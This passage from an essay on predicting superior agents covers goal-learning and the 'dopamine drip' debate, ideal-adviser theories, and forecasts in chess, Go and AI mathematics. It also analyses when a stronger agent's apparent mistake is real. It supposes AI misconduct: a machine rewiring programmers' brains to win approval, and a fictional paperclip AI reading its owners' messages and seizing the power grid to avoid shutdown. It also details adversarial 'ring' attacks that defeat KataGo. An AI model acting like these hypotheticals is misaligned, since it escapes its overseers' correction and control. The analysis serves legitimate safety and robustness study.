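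The reply assumes that the agent has a stable final goal by which it judges everything else. Häggström admits that this assumption makes the reply a bit circular, because such goals may be impossible if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true. People also seem to change their final goals quite often. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, like the ones for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. That is hard to believe, since people have starved themselves to death for political causes. His other suggestion, that humans and machines may differ in this respect, is more plausible. Müller and Cannon's argument is strongest for a mind like ours, with many half-formed aims and no settled way of ranking them.

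### Goals that have to be learned

Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that many superintelligences would start out with unsettled goals. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether paperclips can be 20 nanometres long. If a paperclip must have a decent chance of holding paper, the machine would need to leave some paper in the world and some people to use it.

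Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine has to learn what its final goal is. If it corrects the goal by some deeper standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal all along, but without a standard the change is arbitrary. Petersen proposes that the machine could use coherence as the standard, and adjust any of its goals and beliefs until they all fit together. People arguably do this when they work out what they really want.

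Some philosophers think coherence is enough to make an agent moral. This view goes back to Immanuel Kant, and its best-known recent defender is Christine Korsgaard. Allan Gibbard objected that there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula who wanted to cause as much suffering as possible.

Petersen therefore adds an argument about personal identity. Software can copy itself, split and merge, so there is often no sharp line between a machine's future self and its descendant. He thinks a machine that expects its successors to carry on its projects should see itself as carrying on those of its predecessors, including its human designers. The designers' goals aren't sharply separate from everyone else's either. So the machine would work out its goal by making everybody's goals cohere as well as it can, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

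But a blurry line can still separate very different things, just as noon differs from midnight even though nobody can say exactly when evening becomes night. The machine could also make its goals more coherent by ignoring other people's goals. *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* raises the further possibility that conflicts between the goals the machine might adopt would leave it unable to act at all.

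Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He also grants that his argument may not apply to a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as making objects of a certain alloy, shape and size. The argument gives a stronger reason to expect a machine with a vague goal to find out what its designers wanted, at least if they built it to treat their intentions as evidence about its goal.

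### The dopamine drip

In a popular cautionary tale, programmers tell a superintelligence to maximise human happiness, and it forces everyone onto a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to rewards. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that the story contradicts itself, because the machine is supposed to be so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet it makes a mistake about happiness that would make us doubt a person's sanity.

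He was continuing an older dispute. Yudkowsky had imagined a machine that learned about happiness from pictures of smiling people, and later filled the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In 2006 Bill Hibbard, another writer on AI, objected that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

Loosemore's machine knows that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, some of its probabilities are mistaken, and it has to cut its searches short. If the drip horrifies its programmers, their horror is excellent evidence of an error. To carry on anyway, the machine would have to treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they aren't. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He expects a machine built this way to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. In *Debunking Fallacies in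 the Theory of AI Motivation*, another version of the essay, he says only that it would become "(probably) safer".

Rob Bensinger, a writer at MIRI, summed up the standard reply as "the genie knows, but doesn't care." The machine may understand exactly what its programmers meant, but it will do what they meant only if it already wants to or has some other reason to. Bensinger concluded that people have to make the machine care about the right things while they can still correct it, and can't leave that job to the machine.

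A commenter on *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion of Loosemore's essay, points out that a machine can doubt its reasoning without thinking that its *goal* might be mistaken. If the goal is to make human brains match a certain chemical state, the programmers' horror at a dopamine drip isn't evidence that the drip will fail to achieve it.

To see how much this matters, suppose a machine is 95% sure that its programmers would approve of a plan. If its goal is to do what they want, a plan they approve of might be worth 100 to it and one they hate −1,000. Acting at once has an expected utility of

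$$0.95\times 100-0.05\times 1000=45.$$

If it can ask them first at a cost of 1, and drop the plan if they say no, the expected utility is

$$0.95\times 100+0.05\times 0-1=94.$$

So it should ask. A machine that cares only about brain chemistry gets nothing from their approval itself, and should ask only if it needs their help or wants to avoid a fight.

A machine that checks with its programmers may still have the wrong goal. Yudkowsky pointed out that if its goal were to maximise their satisfaction with its code, it might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why it would do this *before* checking with them, as it was supposed to. He is right that this would break a firm rule to ask before acting, but a machine that only tries to increase their satisfaction has no such rule.

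Loosemore's argument works against stories in which a machine sincerely tries to do what we mean and gets it wildly wrong, because if we can see that nobody meant a dopamine drip, a superior reasoner can see it too. But the argument doesn't apply to machines that want something else, since they aren't making a mistake by their own standards and have no reason to redesign themselves.

Bensinger's reply shows that understanding what people mean isn't enough to make a machine act on it, but it doesn't show that real machines will disregard it. Unlike the literal-minded genies in these stories, today's language models usually interpret people's meaning correctly, and their makers train them to act on it. We can't determine how well that training works just by supposing that the machine is very intelligent.

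### What a better-informed you would want

A machine that did care about us would still have to work out what is good for us, and people often want things that are bad for them. Several philosophers have suggested that what is good for you is what a better-informed version of you, called your *ideal adviser*, would want for you.

Railton defended a theory like this in 1986. His example was Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew all about his condition would want him to drink clear fluids instead, so on Railton's theory that is what is good for him. The informed Lonnie isn't thirsty himself, but what matters is what he would want for Lonnie as he actually is.

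Michael Smith, who used a similar idea to explain what we have reason to do, showed why this detail matters. Suppose you have just lost badly at squash. If you were perfectly rational, you would walk over and shake your opponent's hand. But you're so angry that you would hit him if you went near him. Your ideal adviser would therefore tell you to leave, even though he would shake hands himself.

Smith also thought that if there are moral reasons at all, fully rational people would all want the same things in the same circumstances. If so, a fully rational superintelligence would presumably agree with them. But he needed an argument that rational people would converge, and Gibbard's Caligula is a problem for him too, since it isn't obvious which fact or inference Caligula has missed.

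David Sobel objected in 1994 that there may be no single well-informed point of view from which to compare all the lives you could lead. To know what a life is like, the adviser may have to experience it. But if one of those lives is that of an Amish person who knows very little about the outside world, an adviser who remembers a hundred other lives can't experience it as it really is. Perhaps the adviser could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. Sobel doubted that anyone could make sense of so many memories, and the experience might drive the adviser mad. The adviser might also see your ordinary life as you would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that you'd be better off dead.

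Connie Rosati added in 1995 that what people learn from an experience depends on their character. A timid person and a bold one might know the same facts about life at sea but be struck by different things. To appreciate every possible life, the adviser would need traits that no one person could combine. If the adviser changed enough to manage it, you could reasonably ask why her wishes should determine what is good for you.

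The order of her experiences might matter as well. Ten formative experiences can come in $10!=3{,}628{,}800$ different orders, and someone who discovers religion before philosophy may end up wanting different things from someone who discovers philosophy first. The question of what you would want if you knew everything may then have many answers, or none.

These objections are much weaker when the adviser is only slightly better informed than you are. We know what Lonnie would want because he is missing only one relevant fact, and we can imagine him learning it without becoming a different person. As we add more knowledge and experience, the adviser knows the facts better, but it gets harder to say what she would choose.

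Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, has the same difficulty on a larger scale. He wanted a superintelligence to act on what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A machine that extrapolated his wishes would give him B. Petersen notes that the proposal is close to theories that define right and wrong by the judgements of an ideal observer.

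A superintelligence could simulate far more of Fred's possible futures than Fred could imagine, but if he would want different things depending on what he learned first, even a perfect simulation wouldn't show which wishes to follow. Somebody would have to choose a procedure, and people would disagree about that too. Yudkowsky suggested extrapolating our wishes in the way we would want, but how we would want it done also depends on what we are like when asked.

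He did expect some unpredictability in what a person would end up wanting, which he called *spread*, and some contradictions in it, which he called *muddle*. He wanted the machine to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough. This makes the proposal more cautious, but it also means nobody can say beforehand how much the machine would do. If people's wishes grew further apart as they learned more, it might do almost nothing.

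## How well have people predicted players and machines better than themselves?

People have long played against, bet on and made forecasts about real players and machines better than themselves. The outcomes of many of those predictions are now known, whereas nobody can check a prediction about an ideal adviser or a paperclip maximiser.

A forecaster can misjudge how capable an agent is. Even if they judge that correctly, they can be wrong about how the agent will succeed. For example, a chess fan might expect a champion to win with a fierce attack, but the champion wins in a dull endgame. A forecaster can also be wrong about where the agent will fail, even after watching it win a thousand games.

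### An upset in chess

Every rated chess game tests a forecast, because the Elo formula gives each player an expected score beforehand. Further results tend to correct a rating that is too high or too low.

Single games can still look like spectacular failures of the formula. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) describes how Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, a young Thai player, beat Andrey Esipenko at the Asian Esports Chess Cup. "Super-grandmaster" usually means a player with a rating of about 2700 or more. If Esipenko's was 2700, the gap was 842 points and Liukasemsarn's expected score was

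$$\frac{1}{1+10^{842/400}}\approx 0.008,$$

or about eight points from a thousand games.

This isn't much evidence against the formula. People play many lopsided games, and chess websites write about the ones the underdog wins. A proper test would require collecting all the games with a rating gap of about this size and checking whether the weaker players scored about 0.8%. A young player's rating can also lag behind their strength, so the real gap may have been smaller.

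The game was wild. The players castled on opposite sides, Liukasemsarn advanced his pawns against Esipenko's king, and Esipenko missed several strong attacking chances. Wild games suit a much weaker player. In a quiet game he would probably make more small mistakes than his opponent, and they would add up, but in a wild game one large mistake by the favourite can outweigh them all.

### A two-stone head start

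In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and can capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The weaker player can start with extra stones on the board.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, with a two-stone head start in each. The Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) values this head start at about 17 points. According to the Hong Kong report *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報財經新聞, 2026), Shin began the last game 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning.

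*신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026) reported that Shin lost the first game badly after an early move he hadn't expected. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. If he really had a 99% chance in each game, he would have had only about a 3% chance of losing any of the three. But Go programs usually estimate a player's chances as if both sides would play like the program. The 99% was presumably KataGo's chance of winning from Shin's position against another KataGo, which is a poor forecast of how a human will do from the same position.

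If the lead was 18.5 points each time, KataGo made up 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third. These are only rough measures of the difference in skill, because a player who is ahead can give up points to stay safe, and a program that plays to win doesn't try to lose by less.

In the second game Shin chose a long, standard opening sequence that settled a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. This is the opposite of what worked for Liukasemsarn, because a weaker player who starts level needs something unlikely to happen, while one who starts ahead benefits from a predictable game.

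Even so, Shin said that at one point in the second game he thought he was going to lose. He had come to the match hoping to win all three games, and after the first he thought it would be hard to win even one. So a single game made the best human player much less confident of his strength relative to KataGo, and the next two showed that he had become too pessimistic.

The conditions also favoured him. Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move and had to stop calculating during his turns. According to KataGo's website, doubling the program's speed may add around 150 to 250 Elo points against other versions of itself, so it would probably have been much harder to beat with more time. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, leaves out the two stones, so anyone who read only the headline would have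 got the wrong idea of who was stronger.

Go players used to say that a top professional would need a three-stone handicap against God, meaning the best possible player. Shin's result is at least consistent with that prediction. The best humans had already lost to weaker programs without a handicap. Lee Sedol lost 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie lost 3–0 in 2017, according to 羊城晚报.

### Move 37 and move 78

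Lee's opponent was AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind. Professionals at first doubted its 37th move in the second game, which very few of them would have considered. The move turned out to be excellent, and AlphaGo won the game. The professionals already had good evidence that AlphaGo was strong, because it had won the first game, but they were wrong about how it would win.

People could learn from move 37 afterwards. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of stories about surprising AI behaviour, the researcher Marc Lanctot looks back on the match and cites a 2023 study which found that the creative moves of superhuman programs had made human players better. Move 37 is an example of weak uncontainability because people hadn't foreseen the strategy but could recognise its merits once they had seen it work.

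In the fourth game, Lee's move 78 was one that AlphaGo had not predicted. AlphaGo then made a series of bad moves and lost its only game of the match. Anyone who had concluded from move 37 that AlphaGo's strange moves were brilliant would have misread these. They might have been right about its overall strength and how it usually won without foreseeing that it could fail like this.

To find out whether a program has a lasting weakness, someone has to make it lose in the same way repeatedly, because a single loss doesn't show this.

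### Beating a program by playing badly

羊城晚报 observes that when KataGo leaves a group unprotected, human opponents are almost certain that it has an answer ready. They therefore tend to avoid a fight there. This is the superior-agent argument in practice ("it would not be that stupid"), and acting on it is usually wise.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found positions that KataGo cannot handle. They trained a second program, the attacker, by playing it repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could place stones or pass like any other player. It could also run KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's possible replies, but it had no access to the numbers inside the network. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

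The attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones. It then surrounded the ring while KataGo played elsewhere, and captured the whole group. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions before every move.

A modeller who saw that the ring was in danger would expect KataGo to save it, because saving it is obviously better than losing the game. The argument fails here because one of its premises is false. KataGo is far better than the modeller at Go overall, but worse at judging whether a ring of stones is safe.

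The attacker lost to most amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo. The Elo formula converts a 97% score into a rating about 600 points above KataGo's, which wildly overstates how well the attacker plays. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier argument that games like Go become less like rock-paper-scissors as the players get better. On that view, a program that beats human professionals should hardly ever lose to one that amateurs can beat.

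KataGo's developers rate its networks by having them play one another, and have collected more than two million such games. They pair a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. But these ratings can't reveal a weakness that none of the networks can exploit.

Wang and colleagues found the weakness by training attackers against KataGo, not by analysing Go. They were sure that KataGo had weak spots, because nobody can work out perfect play in a game this complicated, but they didn't know where these were. Their first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker was ahead at that point under the scoring rules in use. It beat KataGo 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker, which was the one that captures rings.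 Someone who had studied only the first attack would have had little reason to expect the second.

The attackers did better when they could predict KataGo's moves more accurately. In one test, KataGo looked ahead only slightly, with eight steps of search per move. The passing attacker won 88% of the games when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but only 15% when it used a rougher model of KataGo. The attacker had a copy of KataGo's network to run, so this result is consistent with the argument that nobody can predict all the moves of a better player unaided.

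Once the ring attack was known, people could use it without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues report that human experts consistently beat many superhuman programs with it. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt in addition to KataGo. A person could therefore predict quite confidently that he would beat a Go program he had never played, and how he would do it.

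### Patching the hole

Humans can easily understand the ring attack and defend against it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that a novice can easily be taught to stop the attack, so it seemed reasonable to expect that a superhuman program could learn to as well. They tested three defences.

KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions with dangerous rings. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against an attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program around a *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. KataGo's networks at the time worked mainly by detecting local patterns, so they might have had trouble with a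 ring that stretched across the board.

The first two defences protected KataGo well from the attackers it had practised against, but new attackers still beat it. The table shows how often the new attackers won. The search figures are the number of steps KataGo took before each move. Tseng and colleagues put the superhuman threshold for such networks at 64 steps.

| Defence | KataGo's search per move | New attacker's wins |
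|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023) | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the same research. The two rows for December 2023 involve the same attacker, so more search helped KataGo. But even with a thousand times the search it needed to be superhuman, KataGo lost more than a quarter of its games to an attacker that relied on a single strategy.

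The transformer program also lost to ring attacks, which suggests that the older kind of network wasn't the cause, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent who builds these rings on purpose, so it may settle on a way of judging groups that works in all other positions.

By this stage people could predict fairly well where KataGo would fail. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring, differing in its size or the stones inside it. Humans found the variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo had to learn them almost separately. The one real surprise was an attack in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from taking one back. This attack won 91% of games against KataGo with 512 steps of search.

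A later network design looks more promising. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two kinds of network and reduced the ring attack's estimated success rate from 70% to 24%. But they tested only 24 recorded games against the original attacker. KataGo's first two defences had also done well against old attackers, so the important test is whether someone can train a new attacker to beat this design.

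KataGo itself switched to transformers in August 2026. Its updates up to mid-September report stronger play, but no test against a newly trained attacker. The earlier transformer program also lost to ring attacks, so the weakness may remain.

### Mathematics sooner than expected

People have mostly known for years that programs are stronger than they are at games, but most forecasters failed to predict when the same would happen in mathematics.

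*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In a survey from December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, 29 years away. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, though formally validating that result could take several years. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

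Todd was more optimistic than most but gave AI only a 7% chance of doing this by the end of 2027. In August 2025 he also predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

He gives several reasons for his mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he wasn't sure whether this would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated how scores rise on this kind of test. If a score takes a certain time to go from 2% to 4%, it should go from 10% to 20%, not just to 12%, in about the same time. Finally, he had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

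According to Todd, the general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but he thinks you would have done well to assume that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

These forecasts are weak evidence that company leaders are the best forecasters. Most of the forecasts depended on whether the faster trend would continue, so they are closer to one test than to many. If progress had slowed, the same leaders would have been the most wrong.

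Most forecasters were right to expect that AI would have little effect on employment or the size of the economy by now. So they could underestimate what AI would be able to do and still be right about how slowly the economy would change. Max More drew a similar distinction in 1998, when he argued that even a superintelligence would have to work at the pace of the organisations around it.

### How the proofs were found

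People who accepted that AI would solve open problems could still be wrong about how. Many expected it mainly to find counterexamples. To refute a conjecture that every object of some kind has a certain property, a machine needs to find only one object without it, and it can try a great many. A proof has to cover every object, which seems to require more understanding.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tested this view on the open problems that mathematicians' papers mention most often. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report a similar share for the 372 results that OpenAI released in October, of which 78, or 21%, were counterexamples.

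The comparison with humans matters because the share of counterexamples also depends on how many conjectures are false. If nearly all were true, even a machine that was brilliant at finding counterexamples would find few. The comparison is imperfect because humans and AI solved different problems and the two counts may share some results. But neither count is evidence that AI has relied on counterexamples more than people do.

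Specialists were surprised as well. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had considered one of OpenAI's results, known as Quasi-Riemann, "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found his favourite trick, replacing a geometric space with a certain object from another branch of mathematics, in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems. He thought the two problems could hardly have been more different.

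Sauer hadn't foreseen these uses of his own method, though he understood it better than almost anyone. His surprise resembles the professionals' surprise at move 37. It suggests that a superior agent's methods can be unpredictable even when they're built from familiar ideas, because there are far more ways to combine those ideas than anyone can try.

### The problems it didn't solve

OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results cover about 9% of them. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the results were full solutions, which is about 6% of the original list. Someone who picked a problem from the list and predicted that the model would solve it would usually have been wrong.

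This was because the model usually made no progress, not because the proofs were full of mistakes. Of the 372 proofs, OpenAI had withdrawn three and repaired fourteen by 10 October.

These failures are weaker evidence of the model's limits than the ring attack is of KataGo's. KataGo keeps losing to the attack even with much more search. The successful proofs each took only about three hours of ordinary computing, so more time or another attempt might solve many of the remaining problems.

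The list also shows that a forecaster can make the opposite of the mistake Todd describes. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a 45% success rate. Someone who applied that rate to the new list would have expected about 1,800 results, almost five times as many as there were. That forecaster might have been right about how capable the model was, but predicting how many problems it would solve also required knowing how hard they were.

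## When does it mean anything to call a superior agent's reasoning implausible?

AlphaGo's move 37 looked wrong to strong Go players but was excellent. KataGo's neglect of its threatened rings of stones also looks wrong, and KataGo loses games because of it. So a weaker judge who thinks a stronger agent has made a mistake is sometimes right. How seriously we should take the objection depends on how often the agent errs, how good the judge is, and what the judge is objecting to.

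### An agent with no visible mistakes

Arbital calls an agent *instrumentally efficient*, relative to a person and within a domain, if its strategy always does at least as well by its own preferences as the best strategy that person can think of. An efficient agent needn't be perfect, since it can miss a better strategy that the person also misses. Epistemic efficiency is the same idea applied to the agent's estimates.

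An efficient agent won't choose plan X if you can think of a plan Y that serves its goal better. When someone predicts that it will choose X, Arbital recommends answering that it wouldn't, because Y would get it more of what it wants. If it has already chosen X, either Y has a flaw you missed or X is better than you think.

When a more capable agent makes a choice that seems implausible to you, how low you ranked that choice is a clue to whether you underrated it or overrated the alternatives. Suppose you rank the thirty legal moves in a chess position. If a much stronger program plays your second choice, your first choice may well have a hidden flaw. If it plays the move you ranked twentieth, either that move is better than you thought or all nineteen moves above it are worse. One misjudgement is usually more likely than nineteen, so the program has probably found a merit in the move that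 you missed. The exception is when you have overlooked a single threat that ruins all nineteen.

According to Arbital, nobody knows of any instrumentally efficient agents outside very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe. Chess programs are far stronger than any human, but if a grandmaster studies a position for hours and finds a move that seems better than the program's, that move is worth checking. An ordinary player who disagrees with the program should assume that he is wrong. The same program can therefore be efficient relative to the ordinary player but not relative to the grandmaster.

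Companies make mistakes that plenty of people can see. Arbital notes that a company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, even though many investors had thought for years that he was the wrong person. They had no way to profit from correcting the mistake, so it lasted. Economics gives us no reason to dismiss an employee who says her company could make 10% more money by doing something differently. A commenter on the same entry considers route-planning software an intermediate case, with about a 40% chance that a route that seems stupid really is.

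Paul Christiano objected that most arguments about superintelligence don't need to assume epistemic efficiency, and his objection applies here too. He thought that when a machine becomes smarter than people in every way, it becomes harder for people to do anything useful, but neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind. Someone who argues that a machine could hide a plan from its handlers can admit that it makes visible mistakes at other tasks. Christiano was willing to assume, at least as a first step, that a machine was epistemically efficient relative to an average college graduate. An expert might still catch such a machine making errors.

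### How often an apparent mistake is a real one

For agents that do make visible mistakes, we can calculate how likely it is that an apparent mistake is a real one. Let $e$ be the fraction of the agent's choices that are errors, $h$ the fraction of its errors that look wrong to the judge, and $f$ the fraction of its sound choices that look wrong to the judge. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{looks wrong})=\frac{he}{he+f(1-e)}.$$

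Suppose the agent errs 1% of the time, and 80% of its errors and 10% of its sound choices look wrong to the judge. In 1,000 choices, the agent makes 10 errors, 8 of which look wrong, and 990 sound choices, 99 of which look wrong. The judge therefore objects to 107 choices and is right in 8 cases, or about 7%.

If the agent errs 30% of the time instead, the judge objects to 240 errors and 70 sound choices, so about 77% of his objections are correct. He is equally good at telling errors from sound choices in both cases, but the better agent makes far fewer errors for him to find.

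A better judge objects to fewer sound choices. If only 1% of sound choices look wrong to her, about 45% of her objections are right, even when the agent errs only 1% of the time. This figure and those in the table are based on the assumption that 80% of real errors look wrong to her.

| Agent's error rate | Sound choices that look wrong | Apparent mistakes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1.6% |
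| 1% | 10% | 7% |
| 1% | 1% | 45% |
| 30% | 10% | 77% |
| 30% | 1% | 97% |

We might expect the 50% in the top row if the agent is far ahead of the judge, because it will find many good moves whose point he can't see. If sound choices look wrong to him as often as errors do, his objection is not evidence of an error, and the chance of one remains at 1%, as it was before he objected.

An efficient agent is the extreme case, because it never chooses something worse than an option the judge has in mind. If an error means making such a choice, all the judge's objections are mistaken.

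A second objection raises the chance that the agent has erred from 7% to 39% if both judges are like the one in the first example and their judgements are independent. If the second judge always agrees with the first, the chance stays at 7%. Judges often share blind spots. Professional Go players learn from many of the same games, so when several of them doubted move 37, that was much weaker evidence than the same number of independent doubts.

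An agent's overall error rate can also mislead, because its errors may cluster. Suppose a Go program errs in 1% of all positions, but in 50% of those where its opponent is surrounding a ring of its stones. A judge who recognises such a position should use 50% as the error rate, which raises the chance that his objection is right from 7% to 89%.

In chess, we could estimate how well someone judges moves by asking them to mark a few thousand as sound or unsound and having a much stronger program check the answers. Nobody could check judgments of a superintelligence's choices this way. We would have to judge the choices by how they turned out, and good choices sometimes turn out badly.

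Being unable to follow an argument is different from thinking you have found an error in it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagined an AI that wants to design a particle accelerator in a certain way and defends the design with a physics argument you can't understand. You can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse because you don't understand the argument. But if you always refuse for that reason, you permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for you.

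If you wouldn't understand the AI's argument whether its design was sound or flawed, your confusion isn't evidence of an error. Your decision should then depend on the AI's record and the stakes. If 1% of its designs are bad, approving them is worthwhile on average as long as the harm from a bad design is less than 99 times the benefit of a good one. If you can follow the argument, think you have found an error, and are as good a judge as the one in the first example, the limit falls to about 12 times. Both figures assume that the AI is trying to build a good accelerator.

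### What exactly is implausible?

Suppose a novelist writes about a superintelligence that runs a paperclip factory and wants only paperclips. It reads its owners' encrypted messages, learns that they plan to switch it off, and seizes the power grid. Then it explains its plan to a journalist, who stops it. A reader who calls this story implausible might mean that a machine so clever wouldn't have told the journalist, that it wouldn't care so much about paperclips, that it couldn't have read the messages, or that the novelist has told the story badly.

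The complaint about the journalist concerns the machine's *competence*. It is a good objection to the novel because the reader can see that keeping quiet would have worked better, and a machine that outwitted everyone else should have seen this too. If a real machine had talked to a journalist, the reader would need to be more careful. The machine might have made a mistake or had a reason the reader didn't know about, and the calculation above would help her decide which was more likely.

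Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* shows how calling an agent's reasoning implausible becomes less meaningful as the agent improves. A moderately strong amateur might beat a chess engine from 1985 and notice that it moved its queen more often than winning required. "It likes to move its queen" was a reasonable explanation of such a move. By 2015, a person without a computer's help could no longer find such habits in a chess engine, and could explain a move only by saying that it probably led to a win.

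If the reader's complaint is that paperclips aren't worth caring about, she is disagreeing with the machine's goals, and the earlier disputes about intelligence and goals apply. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, gives the example of someone who tries to climb Everest without oxygen. Many people would call this irrational, but if the climber knows the dangers and has considered everything he wants, his decision isn't puzzling.

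She would have a stronger complaint if she asked how the machine came to have this goal. It makes sense for a factory's machine to care about paperclips, but she could reasonably expect an explanation if the novelist had made it a chess program. She could also object that the goal doesn't fit the machine's behaviour. If it melted down half its paperclips to make garden furniture, and this didn't help it make more later, she should conclude that it wants something else as well.

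The complaint about the messages concerns what is *possible*. Arbital suggests imagining a paperclip maximiser as a time machine that checks how many paperclips each possible action would produce, then takes the action that produces the most. This discourages us from imagining that we could talk the maximiser into trading with us, and makes us ask whether trade would produce more paperclips. But a time machine is more powerful than any superintelligence. It could produce a 4096-bit encryption key immediately by looking up which key works, whereas a superintelligence would have to work it out or steal it.

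Whether the machine could work out the key depends on the type of encryption. Suppose the owners use a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message and used only once. A four-letter message has $26^4=456{,}976$ possible keys, and each would decrypt the intercepted letters to a different message. The letters fit "STOP" as well as "WAIT", so no amount of intelligence can recover the message from them alone. The reader's complaint is then decisive, unless the machine could have got the key some other way, such as through a camera above somebody's desk. Her complaint would be weaker if the owners used most everyday encryption, which is secure only because nobody has found a fast enough way to break it. The machine might find one.

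Finally, she may be complaining about the story itself. The machine is clever enough to outwit everybody in chapter three but not in chapter ten, because the novelist needed an ending. She is second-guessing the novelist, so replying that a superintelligence is too clever for her to second-guess doesn't answer her complaint.

The writer Maciej Cegłowski criticised arguments in which "A implies B" and "B implies C" both seem obvious only because B changes meaning between them. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) agrees that a lot of low-grade futurism does this, but its author knew of no case where Bostrom had. It also distinguishes such arguments from ones that merely use vague terms. That distinction is right, because an argument can use a vague word like "tall" without error if the word means the same thing throughout. Müller and Cannon think the standard argument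 for AI danger does change what it means by "intelligence". People wrote that argument, so we can judge whether Müller and Cannon are right without being able to predict a superintelligence.

### Could anything count as a mistake?

Someone who admires a superior agent might explain away every apparent mistake it makes. It's then unclear what they mean when they say it reasons well, or reasons at all.

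Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of nature and what the thing is made of. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how we predict that an alarm clock will ring at the time we set. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it should do, given its beliefs and desires.

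Dennett's intentional stance works only if we assume that the agent draws obvious conclusions. In one of his examples, a mouse sees a cat waiting at a hole on its left and cheese at another on its right. We predict that it will go right, because it wants the cheese and wants to avoid the cat. If we thought it might do something "utterly stupid" whatever it believed, we would have no basis for predicting what it would do.

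These predictions can still be wrong. Dennett was willing to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say 35. In another example, someone trains a mouse to take exactly four steps and press a bar for food, then moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned only a set of movements, it would take four steps and poke its nose into empty air. Saying that it wants the food and believes that pressing the bar will bring it commits us to predicting that it should take a fifth step, even though it has never been in this situation.

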